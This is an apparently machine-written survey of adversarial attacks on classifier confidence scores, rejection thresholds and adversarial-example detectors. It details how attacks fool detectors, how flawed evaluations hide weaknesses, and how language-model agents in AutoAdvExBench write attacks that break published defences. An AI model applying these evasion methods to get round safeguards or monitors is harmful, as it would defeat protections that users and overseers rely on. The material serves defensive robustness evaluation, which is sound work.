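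Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. They tested one adversarially trained EfficientNetB0, whose average selective risk reached 57.0% at ε = 0.005, slightly worse than the ordinary version. At ε = 0.0005 it did better, with 14.5% against the ordinary version's 29.2%. They suggest that such training focuses on changes large enough to flip a label and neglects smaller ones that can still disturb a score.

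### Attackers who don't know the right answers

Step 2 of the attack requires the true label, which a real attacker may not have. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that an attacker could use a second accurate model to make a good guess, and that some attackers don't need the true label. Someone who wants a lender to fail could raise the confidence of every "approve" decision and lower the confidence of every "refuse" decision.

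Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, designed attacks that don't use true labels. They distinguished overconfidence attacks, which lower the uncertainty estimate, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it, and tested only overconfidence attacks. Their most effective version finds the label that ranks highest on average across many dropout runs or ensemble members, then pushes all the predictions toward it. Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout similarly pushed predictions toward a wrong label. Accuracy did not drop on ordinary CIFAR-10 images in the tests by Ledda, Angioni and colleagues.

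They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never seen. Without an attack, the systems used uncertainty scores to reject mostly the unfamiliar images first. As the attack's changes to the unfamiliar images grew toward 8/255, the systems began to reject the familiar images first.

Ledda and colleagues call ensembles the least robust method they tried, but Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than a single network. These findings are compatible because Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout and looked mainly at how far the attack reduced the variance of the predictions, while Galil and El-Yaniv measured the ranking. Ensembles give only slight protection at larger budgets, as the last column of the table shows.

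In the newest work, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) applied these attacks to four models that give written answers to questions about pictures. They changed only the picture, by at most 8/255 per pixel value, saved it as an ordinary 8-bit image, and discarded any change that altered even one character of the answer. They tested seven confidence scores on three sets of questions. Before the attack, the typical chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one was between 72% and 83%. An attacker who knew which answers were correct reduced it to 9% or less for every combination of model and question set.

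An attacker who didn't know which answers were right pushed high scores down and low scores up. For the two scores that allowed a fair test, this brought the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one to between 26% and 46%. The attack works because the attacker can use the score to infer which answers are probably right. If a score ranks 80% of pairs correctly, completely reversing its order leaves 20% ranked correctly.

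Khanmohammadi and colleagues then simulated a system that rejects low-confidence answers, with a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. They reused images from an attack on a different score. In the worst case, the system accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After they adjusted for each model's normal error rate, accepted answers were less accurate than all answers in 8 of the 12 combinations. When the attack targeted the system's own score, this happened in all 12, as in the 8.9% example.

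Their defences mostly failed. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal features to produce scores that resist the attack, but the most resistant scores were also the least informative on unaltered pictures. Using a second, independent model to judge the answers helped only when the attacker had no access to it. The second model ranked 65.5% of pairs correctly before the attack, 57.1% when the attacker targeted only the first model, and 28.7% when the attacker also had the second model's gradients.

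The attack also has limits. It needs the answering model's gradients, and the altered images did not work on other models. When answers ran to about 90 words or word fragments, the trained scores of two models still ranked answers better than chance. Other researchers have extended label-preserving attacks to more kinds of model, such as graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them (*The Confidence Trap*, 2026).

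### Forcing correct decisions into rejection

An attacker can also do harm by making correct decisions look unreliable, even if the classifier makes no errors. Suppose the attacker pushes 300 more correct decisions in the 1,000-input example below the threshold. The reviewer now receives 400 cases instead of 100. The same 30 errors are now among 600 accepted decisions instead of 900, so selective risk rises from 3.3% to 5%. With c = 0.2, the total cost is 30 + 80 = 110, compared with 80 for accepting everything. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has to re-examine tumour images because an attacker has made the system's predictions look uncertain.

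Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, put the cost of such an attack in a simple formula:

average cost = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains. They estimate that a person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a model. If the model costs 1 per input and the reviewer 1,000, raising a from 10% to 40% raises the average cost from 101 to 401.

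Their systems use a certifier, a program that looks for a proof that no small change could alter the label, and abstain when it finds none. An attacker who controls training can plant a trigger that makes the proofs fail. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.04, the certifier succeeded for 95.7% of images before the attack. Afterwards it succeeded for only 10.5% of images with the trigger, a small white square in the corner, and for 95.6% of images without it, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. The attack also made many of the labels wrong, although Lorenz and colleagues note that an extra training term can preserve the correct labels. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a related risk, that whoever trains a classifier can lower its confidence on a chosen group of inputs while it still labels them correctly.

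The fallback can also be a larger model that many users share. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a small network on a device that sends an image to a cloud server when the gap between its two highest probabilities is below 0.72. The network sent 46.3% of CIFAR-100 images without an attack and 99.9% when an attacker changed them by up to 8/255. An attacker who saw only whether each image went to the cloud, and tried at most 30 random changes per image, raised the share sent to 88.5%.

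In the simulation, the cloud server could handle about 36.5 images a second. When users made 50 requests a second, about 23 of them normally reached the server. When half the requests came from attackers who forced all of theirs to the cloud, about 36.5 a second reached it and a queue built up, even though the attackers sent no more requests than ordinary users. The 99th-percentile delay for other users rose about tenfold. Other arrival patterns gave increases from 2.3-fold to 12.8-fold.

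Under the attack in *GateDrain*, the small network kept its original label for only 33.9% of images. In practice, attacks often corrupt the score and change the label together. *JevAdvBench* (2026) tests models trained to give calibrated decisions, in a service that sends a decision to a person if its confidence is below 0.8. Of the main model's answers that had been confident and correct, attacks sent 41.3% to a person, and 23.5% of those still accepted were wrong. *JevBreak* (2026) reports that attacks can fill the review queue even when they fail to change a decision.

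Defenders can limit the overload without recognising the attack. Gu and colleagues cap how many images each user can send to the cloud and serve authenticated users first. A stricter version also caps the total from all other users, because an attacker can open many accounts. But that version also turns away honest users, who then get the small network's less accurate answer.

### Why robust accuracy misses both harms

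Robust accuracy depends only on the labels, not the score. Suppose no permitted change can alter any of the 1,000 labels in the example. Robust accuracy is then 92%, the most this classifier can achieve. An attacker can still raise selective risk from 3.3% to 8.9%, or send hundreds of correct decisions to the reviewer, by changing the scores without affecting robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy with rejection uses the score, but it doesn't capture these harms either. A system that rejects every altered version of a correctly classified cat image still gets full credit for that image. Inputs that the classifier gets wrong when clean count as failures whether or not the system rejects them, so the metric doesn't change when an attacker gets those errors accepted. Selective risk and coverage do reflect both harms when measured on attacked inputs.

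### Bounding the damage to calibration

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tried to prove how bad calibration can get when the labels cannot change. The usual measure, calibration error, groups decisions into bins by score:

calibration error = Σ (share of decisions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|.

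In their ImageNet tests, a label-preserving attack with ε = 2/255 raised a ResNet50's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. The most damaging of four attacks raised an adversarially trained version's error from 9.0% to 13.5%. Adversarial training therefore protected calibration in these tests much better than it protected the ranking in Galil and El-Yaniv's test.

Their bounds start from a method that averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. For some inputs, this proves that no change within an L2 radius R can alter the label, and that the score must stay between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They then bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between a decision's score and its correctness, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The worst case puts every correct decision at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit:

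worst Brier score = (1/N) × [Σ over correct decisions (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong decisions u²].

Suppose all 1,000 decisions have a score of 0.92, and the limits are 0.80 and 0.97. The Brier score is 0.074 without an attack and at most 0.92 × 0.2² + 0.08 × 0.97² = 0.112 with one.

Calibration error is harder to bound, because scores that are too high and too low cancel out within a bin, and a small change can move a decision into another bin. In the example, if the attack moves the scores of correct decisions to 0.80 and those of wrong ones to 0.97, in separate bins, the calibration error rises from zero to 0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.97 = 0.26. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst arrangement of scores. Because the search may miss it, they call the result approximate, whereas the Brier bound is proven.

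The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. Each cell with two numbers compares ordinary adversarial training with the better of two methods that train on calibration attacks.

| L2 radius | Accuracy proved at that radius | Worst Brier score | Worst calibration error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86 | 8.7 / 8.1 | 10.9 / 10.0 |
| 0.20 | 74–78 | 10.9 / 10.2 | 27.8 / 27.1 |
| 0.50 | 56–59 | 28.9 / 19.4 | 49.3 / 41.3 |
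| 1.00 | 35–38 | 36.3 / 24.9 | 56.4 / 47.1 |

The bounds are informative only at small radii. A system that gave every decision a score of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 25% under any attack that preserved the labels. With ordinary adversarial training, the bounds at radii 0.5 and 1 are worse than 25%. An attack that changes every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.7, which is larger than every radius in the table. Training on calibration attacks helped most at the larger radii, but on ImageNet it improved the results by only 1 to 2%. The bounds also leave out any decision whose label the method cannot certify at the given radius.

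A bound on calibration does not limit selective risk, which depends on how the scores rank correct and wrong decisions. Limits on individual scores are more useful for deciding what to reject. If a wrong decision's upper limit is below the threshold, no permitted change can make the system accept it. If a correct decision's lower limit is above the threshold, no permitted change can make the system reject it. When the threshold lies between the two limits, as 0.9 does between 0.80 and 0.97, the limits cannot rule out either error.

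## How should a detector be tested, and where do published tests go wrong?

Few detectors come with proven limits on their scores, so most of the evidence for them is failed attacks, and a stronger attack might have succeeded. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares testing a defence to proving a theorem. The researcher has to show that something is impossible, and a wrong proof is much easier to write than a right one.

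Tests that use adaptive attacks can still be flawed. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, using techniques other researchers had already published. They concluded that the problem was how people designed their tests, not a lack of tools.

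### Attacks that leave out the detector

Some published tests never attack the detector. In 2020, Yang and colleagues published a detector that examines a classifier's internal activations. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the original evaluation attacked only the classifier, and the system's robust accuracy appeared to be 99%. They wrote an attack that fools the classifier while copying the features of an ordinary image, and robust accuracy fell below 12%.

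A less obvious form of the same mistake is to treat a run of AutoAttack, a popular package of strong attacks that needs little tuning, as an adaptive test. AutoAttack works well on ordinary classifiers, but its attacks don't take a detector into account, and its creators describe it as a complement to adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also found researchers reusing an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

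### A loss that rewards failed attacks

Researchers usually combine the two conditions for a successful attack, a wrong label and an accepted score, into one quantity to maximise,

classifier loss − λ × detector score,

where the detector rejects an image if its score is positive, and λ sets how much evasion counts. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if its best value does not correspond to a successful attack. With such a loss, even a perfect optimiser can fail.

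Suppose an attacker can turn a photograph of a cat into any of three altered images:

| Image | Classifier loss | Detector score | Outcome | Total with λ = 1 | Total with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | Wrong label, rejected | 7 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −1 | Wrong label, accepted | 3 | 5 |
| C | 0.1 | −3 | Right label, accepted | 3.1 | 9.1 |

Only B is a success, but the attack picks A when λ is 1 and C when λ is 3. No value of λ makes it pick B, because B has a higher total than A only if λ is above 2, and a higher total than C only if λ is below 0.95. A researcher who tried every value of λ would conclude that the detector had resisted the attack.

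Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues call this problem perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). The attack uses its perturbation budget on a condition it has already met and leaves the other unmet. The classifier assigns image A's correct label a probability of about 0.005%, far lower than the attack needed. Even when a suitable λ exists, the attacker doesn't know it in advance, and the value that works at the start of a search may not work at the end.

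### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a rule they call selective gradient descent. Each step targets only the classifier if it doesn't yet give the wrong label the attacker wants, and only the detector otherwise. In the example, the attack stops moving toward A once the label is wrong and starts lowering the detector score.

This rule can still stall, because the change that best fools the classifier is often nearly the opposite of the change that best evades the detector. Each step then undoes the one before. The orthogonal version of the attack removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition. Let c be the direction that best fools the classifier and d the direction that best evades the detector. A step against the classifier then follows

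c − (c · d / ‖d‖²) d.

For an image with only two pixels, c might be (5, 1) and d might be (−1, 1). Then c · d is −4, so a step along c makes the image more suspicious. The formula gives (5, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (3, 3), which is at right angles to d. A small step in that direction moves the image toward the wrong label and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. If c and d were exactly opposite, the subtraction would leave zero, and the attack would have no direction to follow.

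Bryniarski and colleagues tested their attacks on four detectors from 2019 to 2021. The honeypot detector plants patterns during training that attacks are likely to reproduce, then rejects inputs whose features resemble those patterns. Dense layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The sensitivity detector compares the classifier's output with that of another classifier that first transforms the image. The steganalysis detector uses differences between neighbouring pixels. It takes about a second per image, so the researchers ran only the orthogonal attack on it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced the chosen wrong label and evaded the detector at a 5% false-positive rate, with an L∞ budget of 0.01.

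| Detector | Original test | Selective steps | Orthogonal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13 | 83 | 37 |
| Sensitivity | at most 9 | 91 | 93 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | – | 99 |

With the more usual budget of 8/255, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The steganalysis test used a small neural network in place of the original decision rule, so its result mainly concerns the pixel statistics and not the exact detector.

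Neither method is always better. Testing dense layer analysis with the orthogonal attack alone would have made the detector look much stronger than it is. Bryniarski and colleagues advise working out whether their attack suits a new detector before applying it.

### Missing and noisy gradients

All of these attacks need a useful gradient. A defence masks gradients if it makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Rounding is the simplest cause. If a system rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, 0.46 and 0.47 both become 0.5. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack never changes the input.

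The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real system to get its output but, when computing the gradient, substitutes a smooth function for the part that has no useful gradient. For rounding, the substitute can return its input unchanged, because a rounded value is close to the original. Bryniarski and colleagues used a related method on the steganalysis detector, which counts how often certain pixel differences occur. They wrote a version of the counting step that has a gradient.

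A gradient can also exist but be useless for an attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence in which each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. For losses that change this abruptly, they sometimes had more success with attacks that use only the system's outputs.

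Randomness causes a different problem. If a defence adds noise to each input, a gradient from a single run partly reflects that run's noise. The attacker can average over n runs with different random draws rᵢ:

gradient ≈ (1/n) × Σ ∇L(x; rᵢ).

Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the wrong sign about 46% of the time. Averaging over 100 runs reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1 and the share of wrong signs to about 16%. Without averaging, testers can mistake the effect of noise for robustness.

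### The bug in Sabre

Ordinary programming errors can have the same effect as gradient masking. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) re-examined Sabre, a defence that Diallo and Patras presented at a leading security conference that year. Sabre filters each image and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier, rather than detecting adversarial inputs. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against Sabre only 11% of the time at ε = 8/255, compared with 29% for the previous best defence.

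Some of the published figures could not have been right. One was an accuracy of about 93% at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn any image into a plain grey square. On a collection of spoken commands, accuracy was higher under a 20-step attack (96%) than without an attack (84%). The language model GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a standard checklist and screenshots of the results.

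The cause was one line of evaluation code that applied BPDA to Sabre's filter even though the filter already had a usable gradient. This replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Carlini removed the line and increased the number of attack steps on MNIST from 7 to 100. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Sabre's developers then revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each revision:

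| Version | What hid the weakness | Carlini's change | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | New rounding step whose hand-written gradient pointed the wrong way | Applied BPDA to the rounding | Attack succeeds 100% of the time |
| Third | Rounding with a gradient of zero | Ignored the rounding while computing the attack | Accuracy falls from an apparent 90% to 0% |
| Fourth | Gradient steps that raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | Accuracy falls to 4% |

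In the last case, Carlini does not firmly explain why the gradients pointed backwards. But the fault was still evident, because an attack should not make a classifier more accurate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives several simple checks based on the same reasoning. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one, and a gradient attack should beat random noise of the same size. If the single-step attack or the noise does better, the gradient is probably misleading.

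### Planting a known adversarial example

These checks can miss a weak attack whose results look plausible. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore proposed the binarization test, which gives the attack a problem with a known solution. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Create random altered versions of the image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last. Train a new last layer to give the inner versions one label and the versions at the limit another.
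3. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the unaltered image.

Every version of the image at the limit is now an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and gets a different label from the original. An attack that fails to find one is too weak to show that the real system has none. The score is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes attempts. If random changes succeed nearly as often, the planted examples are too easy to find.

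In one evaluation, the attack scored only 0.04 because of another bug, this time in the handling of batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's activations using stored averages. The evaluation code let those averages change during the attack, so the network under attack kept changing. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to 1%.

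Detectors need two versions of the test, and an attack has to pass both. In the regular version, the researcher plants only examples that the detector accepts. But the detector may reject hardly anything in this artificial problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. In the inverted version, the researcher plants examples that the detector rejects, and the attack must find an image that it rejects. The original attack on Yang and colleagues' detector scored 0.26 on the regular version and 0.63 on the inverted one, and its replacement scored 0.99.

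The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. The two that passed were also flawed. In one, the researchers gave the attack the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so when the classifier had already mislabelled an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot reveal this error because its new classifier always labels the unaltered image correctly. In the other, random changes found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, so passing was weak evidence that the attack was strong.

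A high score is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that an attack is strong enough. The attack by Bryniarski and colleagues broke the honeypot detector despite scoring below the pass mark, which suggests that a stronger attack exists.

### AUC and rare attacks

A test that uses a strong attack can still mislead if the researcher reports the wrong measure. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones that would reject half of all ordinary inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports both AUC and the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate for several versions of its detector. A simple version had an AUC of 94.7% but detected only 74.1% of attacks at that false-positive rate.

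This gap is roughly what one would expect if the scores of ordinary and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, an AUC of 94.7% corresponds to 74% detection at a 5% false-positive rate, an AUC of 90% to 57%, and an AUC of 80% to only 32%. Real scores may have other shapes, so a paper should report the detection rate itself.

The share of a detector's alarms that are false depends on how common attacks are, so the detection rate alone doesn't show it. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a 5% false-positive rate. Among 10,000 inputs, it will raise about 500 false alarms and on average 0.9 true ones, so only 0.18% of its alarms will be correct. If half the inputs in a test set were attacks, as in many papers, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. To raise no more false alarms than true ones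 when one input in 10,000 is an attack, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. Under Chow's costs with c = 0.2, rejecting 500 inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly is as bad as making 100 ordinary errors. The detector is then worth using only if one successful attack does more harm than about 110 ordinary errors. That may be true when the classifier screens for malware, but probably not when it sorts a photo album.

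Bryniarski and colleagues use a better measure for adaptive tests. They count an attack as successful only if the same image fools the classifier and passes the detector, and they report the success rate at a stated false-positive rate. Separate figures for the classifier and the detector can hide the fact that an attack failed to do both on the same image. In the earlier example, image A gets the wrong label and image C passes the detector, but neither is a successful attack.

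### Four detectors from 2026

Recent papers differ widely in how hard they test their detectors. The detector in the response-profile paper measures how well an image matches 70 general text prompts, such as descriptions of animals or vehicles, and looks for unusual patterns in those matches. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts a detector built for one network to work with another. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of inputs as a whole differs from ordinary inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, which rewrites the activations of a model that handles images and text as a few active features out of thousands, then counts how many of them are features that attacks tend to activate.

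| Detector | Adaptive attack? | Strength of the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRectify | Yes | Up to 100 steps at 8/255, with equal weights on classifier and detector | AUC 87.7%; classifier accuracy 9% |
| Response profiles | Yes | Three attacks with "detector-aware optimization" | AUC 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, against 98% or more for fixed attacks |
| USAD | Yes | "Well-designed", according to Zhou and colleagues | Reported to withstand the attack |
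| SAEgis | Not in the main tests | Three fixed attacks developed to transfer between models | Precision and recall mostly above 90% on unfamiliar kinds of image |

The GraphRectify result probably overstates the detector's strength. The AUC rose from 83.6% against a one-step attack to 87.4% against 20 steps and 91.2% against 100, so longer attacks were worse at evading the detector. Perturbation waste is a likely explanation. The attack adds the classifier's and detector's losses with fixed weights, and the classifier's loss can keep growing long after the label is wrong. Selective steps would be an easy check.

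Attacks that took the detector into account lowered the response profiles' average AUC by about 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on STL-10. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 79.3% means the detector would catch only about 31% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The paper doesn't give the loss used in these attacks, so it is hard to judge whether a better one would lower the AUC further.

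Neither of the other two detectors, USAD and SAEgis, was tested with rare attacks. With batches of only ten inputs, USAD detected fixed attacks almost every time at ε = 4/255. But Zhou and colleagues tested mixed batches only down to 20% adversarial inputs, while an attacker may send a single manipulated image among thousands of ordinary ones. Harmless changes in the inputs can also trigger an alarm. Half of the SAEgis test images were adversarial, and the threshold was set with a target false-positive rate of 2%. With one attack in 10,000 inputs, that rate would produce about 200 false alarms per attack, and precision would fall below 1%.

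### Can software design the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". That is reasonable for a fixed procedure such as AutoAttack, but language-model agents are different because they can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents do this in *AutoAdvExBench*. They collected 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

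In the March 2025 version, an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but 13% of the real ones. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the real ones. Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to research code, where the weakness may be buried among a thousand irrelevant lines. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

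The agents worked in four stages. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, carried out a working one-step attack on 13 and completed a full attack on 11. Most of the failures therefore came before the attack itself. When a defence had a gradient that pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the remedy. In one case, an agent dealt with a missing gradient by writing a replacement that returned the sum of the pixel values, which is useless for finding adversarial examples.

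Results improved quickly. In the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of the real ones, while a combination of several agents broke 87% and 37%. These figures are more than a year old and probably understate what current agents can do.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new white-box attacks on language models without human help, and the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. Such a library already exists for image detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only known techniques to defeat the thirteen defences they studied.

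## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

Attackers have defeated many detectors, but those failures don't rule out a better design. Tramèr proved a more general result linking detection to classification. Anyone with a detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε could use it to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2 without rejecting any inputs. That classifier would be far too slow to run, but a researcher who claims to have such a detector is also implicitly claiming to know how to build a robust classifier.

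### What the theorem compares

In the theorem, "detector" means a classifier and its rejection rule together. Its failure rate β is one minus its robust accuracy with rejection. For a detector f, an input x with correct label y, and altered versions x̂ of that input,

β = Pr[f(x) ≠ y, or f accepts some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε and mislabels it],

where d is the distance in use, and f(x) ≠ y includes the case in which f rejects x. A detector that rejects everything therefore fails on every input. The detector is robust for x if neither kind of failure occurs.

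Let α be the detector's error rate on unaltered inputs, again counting rejections as errors. Tramèr's theorem turns this detector into a classifier whose error rate on unaltered inputs is at most α and whose failure rate at distance ε/2 is at most β.

### Building a classifier from a detector

The classifier receives an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, and works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, output its label.
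2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If the detector rejects all of them, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the inputs are points on a line instead of images. Let ε be 2, with an unaltered cat at 0 and an unaltered dog at 3. The detector answers "cat" from −0.5 to 0.5 and "dog" from 2.5 to 3.5, and rejects everything else. An attacker who can move the cat by up to 2 can reach only points between −2 and 2, where the detector either answers "cat" or rejects.

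Now the attacker has half that budget and moves the cat to 1. The detector rejects this point, so the classifier searches from 0 to 2. In that range, the detector accepts only points between 0 and 0.5 and labels them all "cat", so the classifier gives the right answer.

The method can fail when the attacker has a larger budget. If the attacker moves the cat to 1.5, the search runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and finds an accepted "cat" at one end and an accepted "dog" at the other. The detector correctly rejects the point at 1.5, but the classifier can't determine which label is right.

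The general proof follows the same steps. Take an input x for which the detector is robust at distance ε, and an altered version x̂ at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will find at least one accepted input, because x itself is accepted and close enough. Any accepted input x′ that the search finds satisfies

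d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x. Since the detector also accepts x′, the label of x′ must be right. The classifier can therefore fail only on inputs where the detector is not robust, so its failure rate is at most β.

This construction turns a finished detector into a classifier without further training data, so any proof that robust classifiers need a certain amount of data also applies to detectors at twice the distance. The same holds for proofs that robustness reduces accuracy on certain tasks. (Tramèr gives the detector's distance in that case as ε/2, but the theorem supports 2ε.) Proofs that robust classifiers take too long to find don't apply to detectors, because the construction puts no limit on the classifier's running time.

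### The same idea in error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares the construction to a standard method for correcting errors in messages. In a simple code, the sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets an invalid message and knows there was an error.

To correct the error, the receiver picks the closer valid message. For example, 010 becomes 000. This works after one flip but not after two, because two flips can turn 000 into 110, which is closer to 111. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. More generally, a code that detects up to n errors can correct up to n/2, rounded down, because any two of its valid messages differ in more than n places.

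Unaltered images correspond to valid messages, and altered images to noisy ones. A receiver has a complete list of valid messages, but nobody has a list of all natural images, so the construction instead checks whether the detector accepts an image.

### Building a detector from a classifier

The theorem has a converse. Given a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2, one can build a detector that withstands changes up to ε. The detector labels the input with the classifier, then searches all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the classifier labels differently. It rejects the original input if it finds one and accepts it otherwise.

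Suppose inputs are points on a line, and a classifier answers "cat" below 1.5 and "dog" above. It still classifies both animals correctly when they are moved by up to 1. The new detector rejects every point from 0.5 to 2.5 because they are within 1 of the boundary. An attacker who can move the cat by 2 therefore can't get it accepted as a dog.

The proof is by contradiction. If the detector accepted an altered input x̂ with a wrong label, the classifier would have to give that label to everything within ε/2 of x̂. This includes the midpoint between x and x̂, which is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would mislabel an input that its robustness guarantees it classifies correctly.

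Tramèr states this result for any distance, but under some distances two images may have no midpoint. If distance is the number of changed pixels, no image lies halfway between two images that differ in three pixels. Midpoints always exist under the L2 and L∞ distances, at least before pixel values are rounded.

Turning a classifier into a detector also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects every input that lies too close to a boundary. The first construction does not have this drawback. With that reservation, and ignoring computing time, Tramèr calls robust detection and robust classification "(near)-equivalent problems". Liu, Chen and colleagues' detector, which rejects inputs whose label is too easy to change, resembles a practical version of the second construction.

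### Checking whether a claim is plausible

Tramèr mainly uses the theorem to check published claims. If a paper reported a classifier with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 4/255, most readers would suspect a mistake, because the best figure without outside training data was about 79% when Tramèr wrote. A paper reporting a detector with 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 would attract less suspicion, because few established results exist for comparison. Yet by the theorem, such a detector implies a classifier as robust as the first, though not necessarily one that runs as fast.

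Detector papers seldom report robust accuracy with rejection. Tramèr calculates a lower bound on it from the figures they do report:

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (error rate + false-positive rate + share of attacks missed),

where the error rate is the classifier's own on unaltered inputs. For example, Raghuram and colleagues published a detector in 2021 and tested it with adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's error rate was 5%. The detector missed at most 19% of attacks at an L2 distance of 4 and wrongly rejected at most 20% of ordinary images. Out of 1,000 images, that means 50 classification errors, 200 wrong rejections and 190 successful attacks. If no image belongs to two of these groups, 440 images fail and 560 remain. Any overlap leaves more than 560, so the claimed robust accuracy with rejection is at least 56%.

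By the theorem, this detector implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at distance 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance, so Tramèr concluded that a stronger attack would probably break the detector.

The same detector's result on MNIST is even harder to believe. The paper's figures imply at least 74% robust accuracy with rejection at an L2 distance of 8.9, which is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to change an image that much can usually replace a 3 with a genuine picture of another digit, such as an 8. The detector can't reject that 8 without also failing on ordinary 8s.

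### An audit of 14 detectors

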